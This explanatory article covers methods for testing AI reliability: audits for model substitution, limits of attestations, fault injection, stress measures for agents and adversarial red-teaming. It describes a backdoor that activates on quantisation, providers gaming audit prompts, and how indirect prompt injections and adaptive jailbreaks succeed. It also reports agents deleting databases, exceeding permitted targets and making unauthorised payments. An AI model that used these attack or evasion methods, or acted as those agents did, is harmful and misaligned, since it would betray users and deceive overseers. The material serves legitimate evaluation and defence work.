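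Across 26 honest services, the highest false alarm rate was 6.9 percent. A customer who audited that service every week would wrongly flag it three or four times a year, so one alarm is a reason to test again before accusing anyone.

When a model's weights are secret, an auditor can compare a reseller's service with the official one. *KBF* (2026) describes a test that identifies a model by the limits of its knowledge. The test caught all 155 of the substitutions that would have saved a reseller money and raised no alarm in 16 comparisons of a model with itself. With so few of these comparisons, the true false alarm rate could still be as high as 17 percent.

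Agents need a different test because providers often add hidden instructions to each request. According to *AgentProv* (2026), these instructions change the wording of answers enough that text-based tests flag honest providers as dishonest. The paper's method compares which tools a model calls, and it told the two models apart in all 630 pairs tested.

A provider determined to cheat can try to get around all of these checks. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned a weaker model to fool fingerprint audits. A provider could also recognise the auditor's prompts and send only those to the advertised model, much as Volkswagen's software detected emissions tests and lowered emissions only during them. The prompts are harder to recognise if they look ordinary and change from one audit to the next.

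### Authenticity and soundness

All these methods test whether a model is authentic, meaning that it matches its record, but not whether it is sound, so a malicious model can pass them. In one known attack, the attacker prepares a full-size model that behaves normally but turns malicious once somebody quantises it. The attacker signs the original, and an honest third party quantises it and publishes every setting. An outsider can then check the signature and reproduce the quantised file exactly, and a provider can serve that file to its customers. Liu and Tsai exclude this attack from what their method can detect, because nobody has made a false statement about the quantisation.

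Training attestations have the same limit. AIBoMGen checks that a dataset has the right structure, so poisoned data in the correct format gets a valid signed record. Similarly, a genuine aircraft part with complete papers can have a design flaw, which every genuine copy shares. The papers show only that a part follows its design, so manufacturers must also show by analysis and testing that the design is safe.

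For the shop with the refund agent, a matching hash means the staff's test results, including any failures, apply to the model on the shop's server. A valid signature shows only who signed the model, so a faulty model can also have one.

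## Stress tests with faults and changed conditions

The shop's 500 test requests came from ordinary days, when the payment service was working and customers wrote clearly. A stress test shows what happens on worse days. Engineers who test electronic parts also use harsh conditions to measure, in a few weeks, a normal-use failure rate that would otherwise take years to observe. People who test AI systems can use harsh conditions to find weaknesses, but they can't yet use them to measure how often a system will fail in normal use.

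### Accelerated life testing

Many chips fail through slow processes, such as corrosion, that go faster when the chip is hot. Engineers calculate the speed-up, called the acceleration factor, with an equation that the chemist Svante Arrhenius proposed for reaction rates:

AF = exp[(Eₐ/k) × (1/T_use − 1/T_stress)]

T_use and T_stress are the temperatures in normal use and in the test, measured in kelvin. Eₐ is the activation energy, the barrier the process must overcome, and k is Boltzmann's constant, 8.617 × 10⁻⁵ electronvolts (eV) per kelvin. Suppose the activation energy is 0.7 eV, the chip normally runs at 55°C (328 K) and the test oven is at 125°C (398 K). The exponent is then about 4.35 and the factor about 78, so an hour in the oven is equivalent to about 78 hours of normal use.

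If 100 chips survive 1,000 hours in the oven, together they have in effect run for 7.8 million normal hours. If failures occur at a constant rate, the 3/n rule supports a claim of less than one failure per 2.6 million hours. The test takes six weeks, whereas the same 100 chips at 55°C would need almost nine years.

The accuracy of the result depends on the equation and the numbers in it. With an activation energy of 0.6 eV, the factor would be 42, and with 0.8 eV it would be 145. The test also covers only failures that heat speeds up, so it does not measure how easily chips crack when dropped. If the oven is hot enough to melt the solder, the chips will fail in a way that they never would in use. Engineers therefore open up failed parts to check that the cause is one they would expect at normal temperatures.

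Nobody knows a law like this for AI. Suppose the shop's staff add typing errors to their test requests, and the refund agent's failure rate rises from 2 to 6 percent. They have found a weakness, but they can't treat one misspelt request as equivalent to three normal ones, because the ratio could be quite different for another model, task or type of error. If they know that 5 percent of real requests contain such errors, they can calculate an overall failure rate of 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 6, or 2.2 percent. That calculation requires knowing the operational profile, and it saves no testing time.

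### What testers can accelerate

Pan and colleagues list three kinds of acceleration for AI tests: use rate, input data and environment. They build on SMART, a statistical framework that one of them, Yili Hong, published with other colleagues in 2023. In SMART, testers plan accelerated tests to look for rare, severe failures.

Raising the use rate means running more requests in the same time, much as a car maker has a machine open and shut a door all day. This needs no equation, because each request is still an ordinary one and counts in full towards the 3/p rule. But it does not speed up changes that happen over time. A thousand copies of the refund agent can handle a year's requests in an afternoon, but this won't test how the agent copes with next year's refund policy or a memory that has filled up over twelve months.

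Accelerating the input data means giving the system harder or more damaged inputs than usual, such as reworded requests or documents with errors. Deliberate attackers also do this, with more skill. Accelerating the environment means changing what surrounds the system, such as by making a tool fail or a database return its fields under new names. Both methods can reveal failures quickly, but we lack a law relating the failure rate in these tests to the rate in normal use.

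### Twelve measures

Rabanser and colleagues have run the broadest stress test of agents so far. They accept engineers' definition of reliability but think nobody can yet apply it to agents in general, because people disagree about what counts as a failure and an agent may meet any web page, tool or instruction. They therefore propose measures that testers can compute now, while the definitions are still being worked out. Pan and colleagues would start with the definitions, which seems feasible for a refund agent but is much harder for an agent that will do whatever its user types.

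The twelve measures fall under four headings. Each runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Dimension | Measure | How testers compute it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded |
| | Mix of actions | Similarity between runs in how often each type of action occurs |
| | Order of actions | Similarity between runs in the sequence of actions |
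| | Resources | Steadiness of cost, time and number of calls between runs |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy with injected faults divided by normal accuracy, up to a maximum of 1 |
| | Environment | The same ratio with changed data formats and tool interfaces |
| | Prompts | The same ratio with reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration | Match between stated confidence and actual success rate |
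| | Discrimination | Share of success-failure pairs in which the success had the higher confidence |
| | Brier score | 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and result |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent broke no rule |
| | Harm severity | 1 minus the average severity, counting only tasks with a broken rule |

An agent that succeeds on a task in four of five runs has p = 0.8, so its outcome consistency is (2 × 0.8 − 1)², or 0.36. Three successes in five give 0.04. Five successes give 1, as do five failures, because the score measures how consistently the agent gets the same result, whether or not that result is correct. Five runs is a small sample for this measure. An agent that succeeds at random half the time should score 0, but its score over five runs will average 0.2.

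Repeated runs matter because an agent with a high success rate on one run can still be unreliable over several. If an agent has a 90 percent chance of success on each run of any task, it will complete a given task five times in a row only 59 percent of the time (0.9⁵). Another agent might also average 90 percent but always solve the same nine tasks in ten and always fail the tenth. It would complete 90 percent of tasks five times in a row, and a company could send the rest to a person.

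One of the two action scores compares the mix of actions an agent takes on different runs, and the other compares their sequence. Suppose the refund agent opens the order, reads the policy, checks the receipt and pays. On the next run, it swaps the first two steps. The mix is identical, so it scores 1. Two of the four positions have changed, so the sequence scores 0.5. This difference may matter to an auditor who has to reconstruct what happened, but probably not to the customer.

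Rabanser and colleagues average consistency, robustness and the Brier score into one number, but they leave safety out so that good results elsewhere can't hide a rare disaster. Their combined safety score can still hide one, because it equals 1 minus the product of the share of tasks with a broken rule and the average severity, where a minor violation counts as 0.25 and a severe one as 1. An agent that causes a severe violation in 1 task out of 100 scores 0.99, and so does an agent that causes a minor one in 4 out of 100. Anyone choosing between them needs to see the violation rate and the average severity separately.

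### How the models did

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that people find fairly simple but that require searching the web, reading files or running code. In τ-bench, the agent handles a simulated airline customer's request and succeeds if the database ends up in the right state. The researchers used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because an earlier study had found errors in the other 24.

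Each agent did each task five times. The researchers set the temperature to zero where they could, to remove deliberate randomness, but results still varied because of rounding and server load. They then had GPT-4o write five sloppier versions of every instruction. One GAIA question about a capital's population became "population of capital of the country w/ eiffel tower?" In another round, they changed data formats, so that a flight database might give a departure time as 2:00 PM instead of 14:00:00. In the fault round, they injected errors into tool calls with a probability of 0.2. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was on a scale of 0 to 100, and used GPT-4o to check the logs for broken rules.

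Over these two years of releases, overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Calibration and compliance improved the most. Confidence estimates from recent models, especially Anthropic's, were closer to the models' real success rates, and the newest models broke far fewer rules on τ-bench. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation.

Discrimination, or how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, improved on τ-bench but stagnated or got worse on GAIA. A user of a model with poor discrimination may know that about one answer in ten is wrong but have no idea which one. Even on τ-bench, picking the answers with the highest confidence worked no better than picking at random for most models.

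Outcome consistency stayed low, and smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a task. Arithmetic may also explain part of the pattern. An agent with overall accuracy a must have an average outcome consistency of at least (2a − 1)², which is 0.64 for an agent that gets 10 percent of tasks right and zero for one that gets half right. A weak model can therefore look consistent because it nearly always fails, and a model that improves from 10 to 50 percent accuracy may become less consistent. Comparing consistency is safer between models of similar accuracy.

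Rewording the instructions hurt performance more than breaking the tools. Most models scored close to the maximum under faults and changed formats, but several lost a lot of accuracy on GAIA when the question was sloppily worded. The best models mostly kept their accuracy on τ-bench. The researchers attribute this difference to the tasks: an airline request allows only a few sensible actions, however the customer phrases it, whereas a slight misreading of an open question can lead the agent to a completely different web search.

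Agents' accuracy and calibration were clearly better on the 26 sound τ-bench tasks than on the full set of 50, which included the faulty ones. If a bad answer key marks an agent's correct solution wrong, the agent appears overconfident. Some of an agent's apparent unreliability can therefore come from faults in the test.

### Injecting faults

*When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) explains that testers inject faults because real ones may be too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous to wait for. Testers can also repeat an injected fault, so they can run the same task with and without it. Netflix made the practice famous with programs that broke parts of its own live service to check that the rest kept working. Engineers call this chaos engineering, and *ReliabilityBench* (2026) applied it to agents.

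The near-perfect fault scores in Rabanser and colleagues' study are partly due to a mild test. In their published pseudocode, the program that injects a fault also retries the call up to three times before the agent sees the fault. These retries succeed with probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. Faults are injected into 20 percent of calls, but the agent sees one in only about 2 percent (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3). On a task with ten calls, it would see at least one fault about 19 percent of the time, so an agent that gave up at every fault would still keep about 81 percent of its normal accuracy.

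Most of the injected faults were also easy to recognise. Ninety percent were timeouts, server errors, refused connections or messages about too many requests, and the other 10 percent were incomplete, garbled or empty answers. The agent would receive an empty answer, the kind that preceded the Replit deletion, in roughly one call in 2,400.

Faults that produce no error message seem to be the harmful ones. *AgentCheck* (2026) describes software that sits between an agent and its tools and alters what the tools return. Five agent set-ups, on models such as GPT-4.1 mini and DeepSeek, each faced ten trials of every fault. They passed 184 of 200 trials when a tool failed to run properly, but only 95 of 200 when the tool ran and returned bad data. An agent has reason to retry after an error message, but it gets no warning when a tool returns a wrong price.

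AgentChaos, a tool by Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026), intercepts the answers that the language model sends to the agent software around it, without changing the agent's own code. A tester can replace an answer with a server error, delay it, empty it, cut it off after 30 percent of its length, scramble its characters or return it in the wrong format. The fault can occur once, on every call, on 30 percent of calls or on the first three. With some combinations and special cases, that makes 65 set-ups.

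Cutting answers short did the most damage. Suppose the refund agent's model writes a ten-step plan and only the first three steps arrive. They look like a complete plan, so the software carries them out and never reaches the step that asks for the manager's approval. If the software had received an error instead, it would have asked the model again.

The project's page for its first release, in May 2026, gives the average loss of accuracy across the faults on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. Each row is a system that combines several model calls.

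| System | With Claude Sonnet 4.5 | With GPT-5.2 | With DeepSeek-V3.2 | With Seed-1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MapCoder, a pipeline | 48.6 points | 49.3 | 46.5 | 46.8 |
| MAD, a debate between agents | 24.2 | 18.3 | 17.7 | 19.1 |
| AutoGen, a conversation | 19.4 | 21.4 | 15.4 | 20.0 |
| EvoMAC, which revises its work over several rounds | 18.5 | 23.5 | 19.9 | 20.6 |

MapCoder is the most fragile system by a wide margin with all four models, but the order of the other three changes. Of those three, the debate system loses the most with Claude and the least with GPT-5.2. The table therefore only partly supports the page's claim that the ranking is the same with all four models, and its conclusion that the design of the system, not the model, determines robustness. A company can't use the ranking to choose among those three designs without testing them with its own model.

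A design that tolerates occasional faults may fail under constant ones. When every call failed, accuracy fell by up to 62 points and the differences between designs largely disappeared. MapCoder dropped 86 points under some combinations of faults.

How much this matters in practice depends on how often each fault occurs. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) comes closest to showing this. Its fault injector copies the mix of incidents reported in 1,774 public code repositories for tools that use MCP, a common standard for connecting models to tools. But people report some faults more readily than others, and the paper calls the result a stress test "rather than a certification instrument". Even a perfect record of public repositories would not show how often a particular shop's payment service times out, though the shop's own logs might.

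Unlike operators, testers know what they broke. In AgentChaos, attempts to identify a truncated answer as the cause of a failure succeeded only 4.3 percent of the time, and developers tended to blame the model instead. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) reports similar difficulty in a study of 275 runs of five systems, which covered ten types of fault and included some runs without any. Language models that read the unlabeled logs were poor at naming the fault and locating it, though comparison with a normal run helped for some faults. A team that stores logs of its normal runs and fault tests can compare them with the logs of a real failure.

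### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

An agent's inconsistency could come from its tools or the length of its tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that uses neither tools nor long tasks. It has 544 short questions that most people can answer, grouped in families of an original and three close variants. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs in front have no steam rising from them.

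The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8 percent when they had to be consistently right across repeated tries and the variants in a family. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) attributes the best score, 92.4 percent, to GPT-6.2 Astra. All five had the ability, since each could solve every family at least some of the time.

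Much of the drop may come from compounding. If four independent answers are each right 97 percent of the time, all four will be right about 89 percent of the time. The lower figure is still more useful to a company that wants to automate a job, since a job usually involves more than one answer.

Neither figure measures how often models fail in normal use. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, got it wrong at least once in four tries. They also wanted failures that people would find absurd. The benchmark is a stress test of input data, and a model that fails 3 percent of these questions probably fails a far smaller share of the easy questions people actually ask.

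It does show where to look for weaknesses. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text. *HumanSightBench* (2026), another test of basic vision, found that accuracy on counting ranged from 4.6 to 27.5 percent. Before its researchers added GPT-6 Astra, all eight models had failed the same 461 of its 2,876 questions on all three tries. Because models can be consistently wrong, asking the refund agent three times to count the items in a customer's photograph and taking the majority answer may not help.

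### Whether better models solve the problem

Until models are perfect, two with the same accuracy can differ greatly in reliability. A perfect model would automatically be consistent, and full confidence would always be justified. But Rabanser and colleagues argue that no current model is close to perfect on realistic work, and that researchers write harder benchmarks whenever models catch up.

Newer evidence supports the first part of that reply. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from her employer, the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead its index of capabilities.

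The objection gets stronger as accuracy rises, however. By the formula for the minimum, outcome consistency must be at least 0.64 at 90 percent accuracy and at least 0.96 at 99 percent, so a separate consistency score adds little on a narrow task that a model almost always gets right. But high accuracy doesn't limit how severe the remaining failures are. A model that gets 99 percent of refunds right could still delete the order database while handling one of the others. Nor does high accuracy limit how much accuracy changes when conditions do.

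Developers can also train models to avoid some of these failures. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model given a very hard or impossible task goes beyond its permitted targets. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did in the test. This fits Rabanser and colleagues' finding that compliance has improved faster than consistency. The more trials the test included, the stronger the evidence that GPT-6 Astra's failure rate is low.

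Rabanser and colleagues also argue that their measures could have exposed the faults in Replit's agent, Operator and the New York chatbot before release. This is convincing for the chatbot, because asking it the same question twice was enough to expose the fault. OpenAI had already measured Operator's missed confirmations before releasing it, so finding the fault was not the difficulty. The right test for Replit's agent would have been easy to run, but someone would first have had to think of it.

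### Which systems the results cover

The newest models Rabanser and colleagues tested are GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and they tested none from Chinese companies. The AgentChaos figures are for older models. Neither study covers Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, so the finding that reliability lags behind accuracy describes a trend up to May 2026, which current models may have continued or broken. Humanity's First Exam does include GPT-6.2 Astra, but it involves no tools or multi-step tasks.

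The agent results also depend on the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and returns their results. Rabanser and colleagues used one scaffold for each benchmark. They list this as a limitation, along with the small number of benchmarks, the AI judge for safety and the temperature of zero, which may make agents look steadier than they are in products. The choice of scaffold can matter more than the choice of model. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning benchmark, with OpenAI's own scaffold and 62.7 percent with a neutral one, according to Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Astra Scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). A shop that wants to know how its refund agent handles a failing payment service therefore has to break the connection in its own set-up, using a copy of its database.

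## Tests under deliberate attack

A fraudster picks the request most likely to make the refund agent fail, whereas a payment service fails at random moments. As with a planted trigger, a low average failure rate is little protection against someone who knows which wording works. The shop therefore needs to know how much effort it takes a fraudster to make the agent fail for the first time.

Makers of burglary-resistant safes have long used a measure of this kind. Any safe will open eventually, so safes are rated by how long they resist skilled testers with a given set of tools. Under the ratings of the American testing company UL, a TL-15 safe must resist hand tools, drills and similar equipment for 15 minutes. A TL-30 safe must resist a longer list of tools, including power saws, for 30 minutes, and a TRTL-30 safe must also resist cutting torches for that time. Only the time testers spend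 working on the safe counts. A jeweller whose guard arrives within ten minutes of an alarm can use such a rating without knowing how often burglars succeed.

Two kinds of attack on language models matter most here. In a jailbreak, a user tries to make the model do something its developer forbids. In a prompt injection, someone puts instructions into material the model reads, such as an email or a web page, to turn the model against its user. Carrying out such attacks to find weaknesses is called red-teaming.

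### The chance of a first success

If every attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

At p = 0.1 percent, an attacker has a 9.5 percent chance of success within 100 attempts, 63 percent within 1,000 and 95 percent within 3,000, which a program can easily make. Under the 3/p rule, the number of clean tests that would rule out a failure rate of p is also the number of attempts that gives an attacker a 95 percent chance of success.

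The formula misleads when p differs between inputs. Suppose an attacker has ten wordings, of which one always works and nine never do. The average success rate is 10 percent, so the formula gives a 65 percent chance of success in ten attempts. A tester who picks one wording at random and repeats it ten times has only a 10 percent chance of seeing a failure. But an attacker who tries each wording once is certain to find the one that works, and can then use it every time. A planted trigger is the extreme case, because whoever planted it doesn't have to search at all.

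When each input has its own probability, the chance that at least one of n inputs succeeds is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

The few largest values often account for most of this risk, and a small test is likely to miss them.

### Forecasting from small tests

A tester who runs 1,000 attacks and sees them all fail can claim an average success rate below 0.3 percent, but that gives little assurance if the model will face a million attacks. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from the same failures by measuring how close each attack came to succeeding. They call this the elicitation probability, the chance that an input produces the unwanted behaviour when the model answers it once. A model that seems always to refuse a request may still comply one time in a million. For a specific harmful output, the researchers could calculate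 this chance from the model's probabilities for each token, without waiting for the model to produce the output.

The forecast takes four steps.

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each test input.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line to them against the logarithm of how rare each one is, such as 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000.
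4. Extend the line to the number of inputs expected in deployment and convert the score back to a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which hydrologists use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a shorter record. It means that when the highest p is written as a power of ten, each tenfold increase in the number of inputs shrinks the exponent by the same factor. Suppose the worst input in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, so the forecast is about 10⁻²·⁷ (0.2 percent) for the worst in 10,000 and 10⁻¹·⁸ (1.7 percent) for the worst in 100,000. In this example, the best attack in a test of 1,000 inputs works once in 10,000 tries, but the best in a deployment with 100,000 inputs would work about once in 60.

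Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using versions of Claude that are now old. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large. A simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores was off by a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the risk, which is the more dangerous kind of error, 72 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the straight-line method.

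Most of those tests looked for one exact output, but a model can word the same dangerous information in many ways. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key piece of information. They forecast whether the worst query would work more than half the time, and were right in 75 percent of cases.

The deployments in these experiments were at most a thousand times larger than the tests, while popular models answer billions of queries a day. Jones and colleagues expect the line to extend that far but lacked the resources to check. The method also assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same source and that attackers don't adjust their queries to the model. It can forecast the effect of many more people trying the same kind of attack, but not the effect of someone devising a better one.

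### Attackers who adapt

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The original papers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded against most of these defences. The researchers, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, chose and tuned an attack for each defence, and succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the 12.

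One of the defences repeats the user's request after any untrusted text to keep the model on task. A benchmark's stock attacks succeeded as little as 1 percent of the time against this defence and a similar one, but an attack that adapted to each defence succeeded more than 95 percent of the time. Human attackers in an online contest with more than 500 participants also found 178 successful attacks on the first defence and 265 on the second.

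Nasr and colleagues blame the way developers test their defences. Many reuse a fixed list of attacks that worked on earlier models, and others run a standard attack program without adapting it to the defence. A developer can adjust a defence until every attack on the list fails, but this shows only that the old attacks no longer work. Three of the broken defences relied on training a model on examples of attacks, which has a similar weakness.

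Newer models are also more vulnerable to attacks that adapt than to fixed ones. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) describes hundreds of thousands of automated attempts covering 7,826 harmful requests. Both models resisted most attacks. Fixed methods of disguising a request almost never worked, and most successful attacks adjusted after each refusal.

Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could fail, not how hard it was to defeat. This standard is usual in computer security and sensible for a system that guards very dangerous information. But it doesn't distinguish a defence that takes ten seconds to break from one that takes ten days, and the second would be well worth paying for to a shop that wants to deter petty fraud.

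### Two thousand attackers

The largest body of public evidence on agents comes from a competition held from 8 March to 6 April 2025 and described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou and colleagues, 2025). The company Gray Swan ran it, and the UK AI Security Institute and leading AI companies sponsored it. Almost 2,000 participants attacked agents built on 22 models in 44 simulated workplaces, each with its own tools, rules and forbidden outcomes. For example, an agent might have access to patients' records and be forbidden to disclose any of them to a stranger. Participants didn't know which model they were attacking, but they saw the results at once and could try again. AI judges scored the attempts, and human experts heard appeals.

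Participants made about 1.8 million attempts, and about 62,000 succeeded. The prize pool was $171,800, or less than $3 per successful attack.

The competition's success rate depends on how it is counted. Attacks succeeded in about 3.4 percent of attempts and 12.7 percent of user sessions. The rate per forbidden behaviour was 100 percent, because participants repeatedly got every model to commit every type of violation they were aiming for. The per-attempt rate makes the agents look safest, but the per-behaviour rate is the one that matters if a single violation is a disaster. The per-attempt rate also depends on more than the models, since it combines attempts by experts and beginners, and some prizes rewarded the number of successes, which gave participants a reason to reuse whatever worked.

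Attacks through material that an agent reads succeeded in 27.1 percent of sessions, compared with 5.7 percent for attacks in direct conversation. For forbidden actions, such as an unauthorised payment, the rates were 36.8 and 4.2 percent. The refund agent reads complaints, receipts and order notes written by strangers, so testing it only through chat would miss the type of attack that succeeds more often.

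The organisers then selected 4,700 successful attacks and ran them on 19 models, including two that had not been in the competition. With one attack per behaviour, models broke the rules for 20 to 60 percent of behaviours. With ten, most models broke them for close to 100 percent. At the average success rate of 3.4 percent per attempt, at least one of ten attempts would succeed only about 30 percent of the time. An attacker who reuses other people's successful attacks therefore needs far fewer attempts than the average suggests.

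Attacks that beat the most robust models also tended to work on the others, and models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses. If a company uses one model to check another, a single attack may therefore defeat both. Zou and colleagues found little sign that larger or more capable models were safer. In the UK institute's analysis of the competition data, capability accounted for only about 10 percent of the variation in robustness.

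Gray Swan has since repeated the exercise with newer models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, or 3.2 percent. This rate is not directly comparable with the earlier 3.4 percent, because the second competition covered only attacks through material that agents read and had different scenarios and participants. All 95 attacks that the organisers published had worked on a Qwen model, but none had worked on the closed models, so not every attack transfers between models.

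### Effort in hours and dollars

The red team at the UK's AI Security Institute measures how long experts need to find a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across a wide range of forbidden requests. These times are the closest thing AI has to the ratings that state how many minutes a safe can resist a break-in. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compares two leading models released six months apart. For requests about biological weapons and similar misuse, the experts needed 10 minutes with the first model and more than 7 hours with the second, about 40 times as long. The experts have found a universal jailbreak for every system they have tested.

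The factor of 40 rests on only two searches, and the length of a search depends heavily on luck. If two models are equally hard to jailbreak, and a team has the same chance of succeeding in every minute of work, the second search will still take more than 42 times as long as the first in about one pair out of 43. Safeguards probably did improve, especially as several companies had added new layers of protection, but the true ratio could be far from 40.

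The improvement was also uneven. According to the AI Security Institute, simple, widely known jailbreaks still worked on some recent models, and a model that resisted for hours on biological requests was often much easier to defeat on other topics. Models with downloadable weights are especially hard to protect, because a user needs few resources to remove the training that makes them refuse. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported the latest time in May, when it said the red team had needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot. This is not a decline from the earlier figure of seven hours, because the topic is different.

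Estimating an attack's cost in money makes it easier to compare with what the attacker stands to gain. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably get four leading models to help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The costs differed more than a hundredfold between models. Attacks succeeded against Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. No attack in the test succeeded against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for either below an estimated $14,000. Like a safe's rating, the $14,000 figure is a lower limit for the kinds of attacker specified.

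A fraudster won't spend $14,000 to win one $30 refund, but once the first attacker has paid to find a working attack, later ones may pay almost nothing to reuse it. The jailbreak that took the UK experts 10 minutes was already public. Burglary ratings for safes are less affected by this problem, because every burglar has to cut through new steel.

Faddi and colleagues (2025) treat attack strength as a stress level in a reliability model, much as engineers treat temperature in an accelerated life test. If the shop had its agent attacked with budgets of 1, 10 and 100 hours, it could plot success against effort and estimate the risk at 30 hours. Extending the curve to 1,000 hours would be much riskier, because a stronger attacker may find an entirely different weakness, whereas a hotter oven speeds up the same corrosion. A curve drawn through the stock attacks on the defences in *The Attacker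 Moves Second* would not have predicted a jump from 1 to 95 percent.

### Pressure over a conversation

Effort can also build up within one conversation, as a user keeps pushing after the first refusal. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025), in *Time-To-Inconsistency*, analyse this with survival analysis, the branch of statistics that engineers use for the lifetimes of parts. Its central quantity is the hazard h(t), the chance that a model fails at turn t if it has not failed before. The chance of getting through the first t turns without a failure is

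S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t)).

If the hazard is p at every turn, S(t) is (1 − p)ᵗ, and the chance of failure follows the earlier formula for a first success. The hazard is useful because it can change from turn to turn. A model with a 5 percent hazard at every turn has a 66 percent chance of surviving eight turns. A model with no hazard for four turns and a 10 percent hazard for the next four has almost the same chance, but a test that stopped after four turns would find no failures.

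The researchers tested nine models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 700 questions from 39 subjects. They kept only conversations in which the first answer was right, then sent up to eight follow-up messages pressing the model to change it. They counted the first wrong answer as the failure. If the model was still right at the end, they recorded only that it had lasted at least eight turns. The data cover 36,951 turns.

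An abrupt change of content from one message to the next raised the hazard most. For GPT-4o, each one-unit increase on the paper's scale of change multiplied the hazard by about 4.7 on average, though the effect varied from turn to turn. Li, Krishnan and Padman also report that change accumulated over the whole conversation lowered the hazard, and they suggest that models adapt to gradual shifts.

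The evidence for this second finding is inconsistent. Elsewhere in the paper, the quarter of conversations with the most accumulated change is the high-risk group. These conversations typically failed after 4.2 turns, while low-risk ones lasted 7.8 turns or more. One of the checks also uses the total change over each whole conversation. If that total stops at the failure, longer conversations will have more accumulated change because they lasted longer.

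Li, Krishnan and Padman turned their model into a monitor that raises an alert when the estimated chance of failure within the next two turns is too high. Of 88 test conversations that ended in failure, it flagged 76 percent in advance, usually by about two turns. It also flagged 19 percent of the 52 that did not fail. If only 1 percent of conversations were heading for failure, about 96 percent of alerts would be false at those rates. The researchers ran the monitor on finished conversations, so they could not test whether stepping in would have helped.

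These conversations tested whether a model would abandon a correct answer to an exam question. The shop could test its refund agent the same way by counting an unauthorised payment as the failure, but the hazard figures would not apply to that test.

### What a passed attack test supports

An attack test that finds nothing supports only the claim that these attackers, with this budget, had not succeeded by this date. Pan and colleagues include adversarial conditions in a system's operating envelope, so anyone who claims a system is reliable should state which attackers the claim covers.

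Suppose the shop pays five experienced testers to spend 40 hours each trying to get an unauthorised refund. They can write complaints and upload receipts, but they can't see the agent's instructions. None of them succeeds. If their chance of success was the same in every hour, the 3/n rule supports a claim of less than one success per 67 hours for attackers with similar skill, tools and access. The claim doesn't cover a former employee who knows the instructions, or someone with a better attack program. It also doesn't give the chance that a fraudster will succeed next year, which depends on how many people try and how good they are.

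The date matters even more than it does for ordinary tests, because a new attack can invalidate last month's pass even if the system hasn't changed. A failure can also go out of date once the developer fixes the weakness. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and three days later the US government restricted access because of a jailbreak that concerned its hacking abilities, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, after Anthropic had dealt with the jailbreak. On FAR.AI's leaderboard, published on 29 July, Fable 5 withstood every attack. This result doesn't contradict the earlier jailbreak, since the attackers and dates were different.

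### Competitions and bug bounties

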